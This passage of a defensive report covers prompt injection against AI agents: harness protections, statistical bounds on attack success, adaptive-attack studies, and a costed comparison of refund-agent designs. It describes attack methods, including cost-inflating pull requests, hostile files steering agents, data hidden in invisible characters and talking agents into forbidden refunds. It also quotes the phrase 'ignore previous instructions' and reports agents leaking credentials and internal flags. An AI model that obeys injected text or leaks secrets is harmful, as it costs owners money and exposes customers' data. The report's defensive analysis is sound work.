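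Deleting Markdown files also blocks legitimate changes to a project's documentation, and it may not stop every attack. Gemini's harness loads custom commands from another type of file, which the researchers didn't test as a route for attacks. An owner who deletes particular file types would have to check the list of types after each update to the harness.

Only the trusted list stopped the attack that runs up the owner's bill. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a long answer. The harness resends the whole conversation at each turn, so one pull request cost $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, and $0.32 even when the model refused. A broker wouldn't help unless it also capped spending, because the attacker spends the owner's money without ever seeing the model provider's key.

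The trusted list appears to be the best single measure, and in this test the only effect of adding the other three was to lose one more harmless task. But it stopped all nine attacks because they all came from strangers. It does nothing about a malicious instruction file that somebody has already accepted into the project, which the other measures might still catch. It also denies automatic review to newcomers, whose contributions may need it most. With only five harmless tasks, each lost task moves the score by 20 percentage points, so the table is a rough guide to how much harmless work each measure prevents.

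### How many clean runs are enough

Where protection depends on the model's choices, a test gives only an estimate of how often an attack succeeds. Suppose an injection fails in all *n* runs. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the Wilson score interval, a standard statistical method, gives a range of rates that fit the result. It keeps every rate *p* that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p) / n

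where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, so z² is 3.84. With no successes, p̂ is zero. Dividing both sides by *p* and rearranging gives the highest rate that fits:

p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

| Runs, all clean | Highest success rate that fits |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 3,840 | 0.1% |

GitInject's five clean runs per model are consistent with an attack success rate of up to 43%. An attack that worked one time in five would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Lowering the bound to 1% would require 380 clean runs, which at GitInject's speed would take between 6 and 13 hours one after another, for a single attack on a single model. Even a 1% bound is not very reassuring for an agent that anyone can contact, because a persistent attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

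The formula assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. GitInject's repeated runs always agreed, so more repeats would probably have added little, and the ten rewordings were a better use of the time. A run also counts as clean only if the agent did its job. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the test of the 43 hidden instructions found on GitHub. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted all of them but returned no answer in 22 of the runs. An owner who counts only successful attacks would miss that the agent had stopped working.

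### Attackers who adapt

The bound applies only to the attacks in the test, and a real attacker can change the attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions in the model's text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which tested several defences on a small model. The best fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time.

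Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how much the result also depends on the attacker's ability. They ran 16 attacking agents at once, in eight teams that shared notes and could see each other's best attempts, and allowed up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. When the attackers used Gemini 3.6 Flash, the target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. For those roughly 15,000 consecutive failures, the formula gives a bound of less than 0.03%. When the attackers used Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded within 150 attempts in 13 scenarios and within 320 attempts in 34.

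These figures overstate the danger to a Google customer, because the researchers switched off the defences that Google normally runs around the model. The goals were also harmless, which may make a model less likely to resist. But the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted attack in only one of 100 scenarios, and a company that runs such a model itself has to supply its own defences. An owner should test with the strongest attacking model available and repeat the test when a stronger one comes out.

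Hardening a system also calls for retesting it, because the changes can move a leak somewhere else. In a study by Niu and colleagues, one hardened platform replaced free-text notifications with a form. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been leaving credentials out of the free text, but it entered them in the form because a value was required. Overall, hardening cut the attack success rate from 70% to 22% for GPT-5.4 but barely changed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

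Protections in ordinary software hold up better against adaptive attackers than those that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences meant to stop a model from leaking secrets in its instructions. The tests included more than 20,000 attacks and used an attacking agent that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was a program that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Because this program checks only replies, it would not stop an agent from sending the same secret through a tool call.

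## Choosing a design: one refund job built four ways

A test can show whether a limit holds, but the owner still has to decide which limits are worth the work they prevent. Suppose an online shop gets 200 emails a day from customers with problems, and no more than 40 of them normally lead to a refund. The shop's payment key can refund any of its last 12,000 orders, which average $60 each and total $720,000.

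The shop in this example is invented, but its payment service follows the rules of Stripe, a large payment company. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that refunds on an order can't add up to more than the customer paid, and that the money can only go back to the original payment method. An attacker therefore can't send other customers' refunds to their own card, but they can buy something, get a refund and keep the goods, or refund everybody to hurt the shop. Refunds are also hard to undo. The shop can cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in Stripe's web dashboard.

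### The four designs

The simplest design gives a free-form agent the payment key and a shell. Anyone who emails the shop can try to manipulate the agent, and in the worst case the shop loses the full $720,000. A thief who copies the key can also issue refunds from another computer until the shop cancels it.

The shop could instead keep the key in a credential broker, so the agent has no secret to leak. If the broker has no rules, the worst case is still $720,000, because the broker adds the key to every refund request. Stripe's *Rate limits* gives a standard limit of 25 requests a second for each type of operation. At that rate, the agent could refund all 12,000 orders in eight minutes.

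A broker with caps does much better. Suppose it refuses any refund above $150 and any after the fifth in a run. One run can then refund at most $750, and 200 runs a day can refund up to $150,000, or more if an attacker sends extra emails. A cap of 40 refunds a day across all runs lowers the worst case to $6,000 a day. An attacker would need orders of $150 or more to reach that figure, since 40 average orders total only $2,400.

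The fourth design is a script in which the model returns only an order number and a reason:

```
answer = model("Give the order number and one reason from the list: " + email.text)
# the model gets no key and no tools

order = shop.find(answer.order_number)
if order not found
   or answer.reason not in [damaged, never arrived, sent back]
   or order.customer is not verified_sender(email)
   or order.already_refunded:
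    pass the email to staff
else:
    payments.refund(order, order.price)     # KEY: only in this step
    send the standard reply
```

A customer can still lie about a damaged parcel, and each lie that works costs the shop about $60. The same lie might also fool a member of staff. A fraudster with ten orders can try ten times, but only after paying for all ten. The ownership check depends on how well the shop verifies the sender. Anyone can put a false address on an email, so it is safer to make customers log in.

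The script never takes the refund amount from the model. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) shows why with a demonstration in which an attacker asks an agent to refund $10,000 on a $149 order. Saboo and Dong enforce the refund limit in software rather than in the prompt, but their sample code does this weakly. It looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword, and it recognises a permitted refund by the figure 149.00, which works only for the demonstration. Their agent also signs each refund cryptographically. The signature shows which agent issued the refund and whether anyone altered it later, but a manipulated agent would sign a fraudulent refund too.

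These dollar figures leave out what an agent might write to customers. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a refund agent had instructions in its notes not to reveal the shop's internal flags, but still told the customer that their profile contained concerns about past refund behaviour. The script can't make that mistake because it sends only standard replies.

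### What the flexibility is worth

A free-form agent can handle more of the unusual emails, such as one from a customer who received somebody else's parcel. Suppose the script passes 30 emails a day to staff and the agent behind the capped broker passes on 10. At six minutes an email and $30 an hour, each email costs $3 in staff time, so the script costs $90 a day and the agent costs $30.

In return, the script reduces the loss from a worst-case attack from $6,000 to $60. If *p* is the chance of such an attack on a given day, the agent is cheaper when

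p × (6,000 − 60) < 60

which means that *p* has to be below 60/5,940, or about 1%. The agent is worth its risk if a worst-case attack happens less than once in 99 days.

For comparison, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition. At that rate, two skilled attempts a day would give about a 1% daily chance of a successful attack, and three would give 1.5%. Most shops probably don't attract two skilled attackers a day, but emails cost almost nothing to send, so one attacker could make several attempts.

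The result depends heavily on some of the assumptions:

| Change to the example | The agent is cheaper if the daily chance is below | Equivalent to one attack in |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0% | 99 days |
| Staff need three minutes per email | 0.5% | 198 days |
| The script passes on 15 emails a day | 0.25% | 396 days |
| The attacker finds only $60 orders | 2.6% | 39 days |
| The broker has no daily cap | 0.04% | 7 years |
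| The broker has no caps at all | 0.008% | 33 years |

The caps matter far more than the staff figures. The last row also understates the risk to a small shop because it compares averages, and a shop that loses $720,000 once may not survive to benefit from 33 years of savings.

The numbers of emails that go to staff are guesses, and a real shop should measure them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this: run an agent on cases with known answers, find the cheapest rule for passing cases to people that reaches a chosen level of reliability, and then check the rule on cases that were set aside. In a test on 750 questions about patients' records, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly on its own and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. On 200 emails a day, that difference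 would be about 19 emails, or $58. Choosing between two models with similar accuracy could therefore matter as much to the shop as choosing between the script and the agent.

The shop could also combine the designs by having the script handle the routine emails and pass the other 30 to an agent that can look up orders and draft answers but can't issue refunds. If the drafts cut staff time to three minutes an email, this would cost $45 a day, only $15 more than the capped agent. The staff should see the customer's original email and the order beside each draft, since a hostile email can influence what the agent writes.

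### Questions that decide the choice

The break-even calculation divides the savings from flexibility by the cost of an attack. Answering four questions about a job gives a rough idea of both without arithmetic.

A script is possible only if someone can write down the steps in advance, which can be done for refunds. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight duties for a refund agent, including verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy for the item and confirming eligibility before any money moves. Ordinary code can do most of this. A model is needed mainly to understand the email, and to write the reply if a standard text won't do.

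The more varied the shop's emails are, the more of them the script passes to staff, and if every email is different, it passes on most of them. If nearly all the emails concern damaged or missing parcels, an agent adds little.

An attack is more likely when the job involves reading text written by outsiders. An agent that reads only the shop's own stock records can still make mistakes or overstep its task, but a stranger has no easy way to manipulate it.

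An attack does less harm when people can undo the agent's actions. A maintainer can fix a wrong label on a bug report in a minute. If the most harm an attacker can do in a day is less than the agent's benefit that day, the agent is worth using even if an attack succeeds every day. The bug-labelling agent meets this condition once broker rules restrict it to one label on one report.

### The questions applied to real jobs

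Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who described the action-selector and map-reduce patterns, worked through ten jobs and listed the drawbacks of each design they considered. The table applies the questions to six of these jobs. Its last two columns give a design from their paper and a weakness they concede.

| Job | Steps known in advance? | Outsiders' text | Hardest to undo | Suggested design | Conceded weakness |
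|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise product reviews | Yes | Reviews | Nothing | One model call per review, with fixed categories | A fake review can claim every good quality |
| Answer a furniture shop's customers | Mostly | The customer's message | A cancelled order | Match each message to a list of approved requests | It blocks reasonable requests that nobody foresaw |
| Manage email and calendar | Once the user has asked | Emails and invitations | A sent email | Plan first, with a separate reading model | A reply can hide private data in invisible characters |
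| Answer questions from a database | Once the user has asked | Questions and stored records | Leaked data | Write the analysis code before seeing any data | The agent can't judge whether the results answer the question |
| Sort a user's files | Sometimes | File names and contents | A private file copied to a public drive | One model call per file, with fixed answers | Some tasks don't divide up this way |
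| Write software | No | Documentation and other people's code | Harmful code in a release | A reading model passes on only a strict description of each function | The agent loses all explanations and examples |

The review summary suits a script because its steps are known and it changes nothing. The furniture shop resembles the refund example. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a looser design for the shop, in which a classifier first checks whether a message is about furniture. An attacker can bypass this check by putting a furniture question and an unrelated request in one message, because the classifier labels the message as a whole.

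For the email assistant, they expect planning first to reduce usefulness only slightly, because the choice of steps should rarely depend on what strangers write. The content of a message is harder to protect. They suggest that the user approve each email before it is sent, which is a small burden on a computer screen but a larger one with a voice assistant. Even a careful user could miss invisible characters in the email.

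A list of harmless-looking commands can mislead a designer, as the file assistant shows. Even if the agent commits in advance to using only search and move commands, a hostile file can get it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. Separate model calls with fixed answers prevent this.

Software development gets an unfavourable answer to all four questions. The paper's safest design for it gives the coding agent only formal descriptions of outside code, with function names limited to 30 characters, for example. Asking the user to approve risky steps is less reliable, because a manipulated agent can avoid the step that needs approval. For example, it can add a malicious package to the program's dependencies for the user to install later. A closed sandbox, a credential broker, limits on writes and human review of the finished code suit this job better than a script.

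Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

### How fixed and free-form designs compare in tests

In 2024, a scripted workflow could beat agents even at repairing software. *Agentless* (2024) describes a system that always found the faulty code, wrote a repair and checked it, without letting the model choose the next step. It fixed 96 of the 300 bugs (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test, at $0.70 each. That was the best result of any open-source system at the time. Agents have since gone far beyond 32%, and the test by Jacob and colleagues showed that they now fix many fewer bugs when limits are placed on what they can read.

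*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It compares a fixed, hand-built workflow with an agent that could use the same tools in any order, on each of 19 tasks, including medical calculations, tax questions and trip planning.

| | Fixed workflow | Free-form agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 |
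| Tasks on which it scored higher | 12 | 7 |
| Average cost per 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 |
| Score on retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Retail cost per 100 cases | $4.75 | $7.03 |

The workflow was cheaper on all 19 tasks. But the comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning the systems, while the agent ran on a default prompt. Both designs used DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025, and the agent might make better use of its freedom with a stronger model.

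The retail task is the closest to the refund job, and the agent scored slightly higher on it. At these prices, handling 200 emails a day with the agent would cost the shop about $4.60 more than with the workflow, which only slightly reduces the agent's $60 advantage. Neither score is high enough for a shop to leave the system unattended. Newer models do better. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working as an ordinary agent, completed 80% of the retail tasks in a later version of the same benchmark.

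Kang and colleagues tested a design between a script and a free-form agent. After each customer message, a second model identifies which step of a written procedure the conversation has reached and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. They counted a task as reliable only if the agent completed it in all four attempts.

| Customer service for | Share of rules that require a fixed order | Reliable tasks, agent alone | Reliable tasks, with the guide |
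|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom company | 54.0% | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Online shop | 3.6% | 59.6% | 61.4% |

The guide helped most in telecom, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, give an instruction and check the result, in that order. In the shop, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most shop rules are conditions that must be met before a change, such as verifying the customer's identity and getting their consent, and software can often check these when the change is requested. A refund job therefore benefits more from checks when the refund is paid than from a prescribed conversation.

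The guide costs about $0.40 a conversation, so 200 emails a day would cost $80, more than the $60 the free-form agent saves. It also doesn't replace firm limits. On 20 airline tasks in which customers tried to talk the agent into forbidden changes, 20% of attempts succeeded against the agent alone and 8.7% succeeded with the guide. The guide blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but an agent that immediately tries again gets through.

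When Kang and colleagues removed the second model and wrote the procedure into the agent's prompt instead, the agent completed permitted changes no more reliably than it had without the procedure. Better prompts can still help in other settings. *Beyond IVR* (2026) found that customer-service agents were more reliable when their prompt changed with the step they had reached than when it stayed fixed. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), agents passed more checks on the same 12 tasks, at a similar cost, when their instructions named the exact files and formats.

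When researchers last surveyed companies, most had chosen fixed steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) closely examined 20 systems and found that 16 followed a workflow that people had defined, usually because the teams wanted control and human oversight. One of them always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the agent has freedom only within each step. In the survey, 68% of agents took fewer than 10 steps before a person intervened. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the study covered 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. These figures are about a year old and may understate how much freedom companies now give their agents.

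### Whether limits become dead weight

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. They expect better models and attack detectors to reduce successful attacks but not rule them out. They therefore recommend building agents for particular jobs, with limits that make certain harms impossible.

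Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the maximum amount of text it could process, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the model's context from time to time. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't stop early, and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic concludes that designers should keep questioning their assumptions about what a model can't do, but it also reports that harnesses built for one kind of task do very well in narrow fields.

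The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the limits serve different purposes. The resets made up for a weakness in one model. The refund script's rule that a customer can get a refund only once, and only on their own order, doesn't depend on how capable the model is. A shop would apply the same rule to an experienced employee, which is a good test of whether to keep a limit. Passing 30 emails a day to staff fails that test. The script does it because a short list of reasons can't cover unusual cases, so the shop should measure it again whenever a better model comes out.

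Anthropic's objection to relying on narrow tokens would matter for the refund job if a more capable model learned to choose the most expensive orders, but the daily cap would still limit the loss to $6,000.

Better models could also make the free-form agent the better choice by making successful attacks rarer. But the shop would need evidence that the daily chance of one is below 1%, which takes hundreds of test runs without a failure even for a single attack. Lowering the cap is easier. A cap of 20 refunds a day reduces the worst case to $3,000 and doubles the break-even chance to 2%, provided that honest customers rarely need more than 20.

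A strong model can also write the workflow instead of running the job. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise fixed workflows for eight of their tasks over five rounds. The best set of workflows averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for those that people had written, but the researchers reported the best round for each task, which makes the result look better. On three tasks, the model also wrote programs that ignored the provided tools and solved the problems without any model calls. Such a program might be fine for planning a trip, but a shop would have to read the code before giving it a payment key. That one review would cover every email until somebody changed the code, whereas a free-form agent makes new choices for each email.
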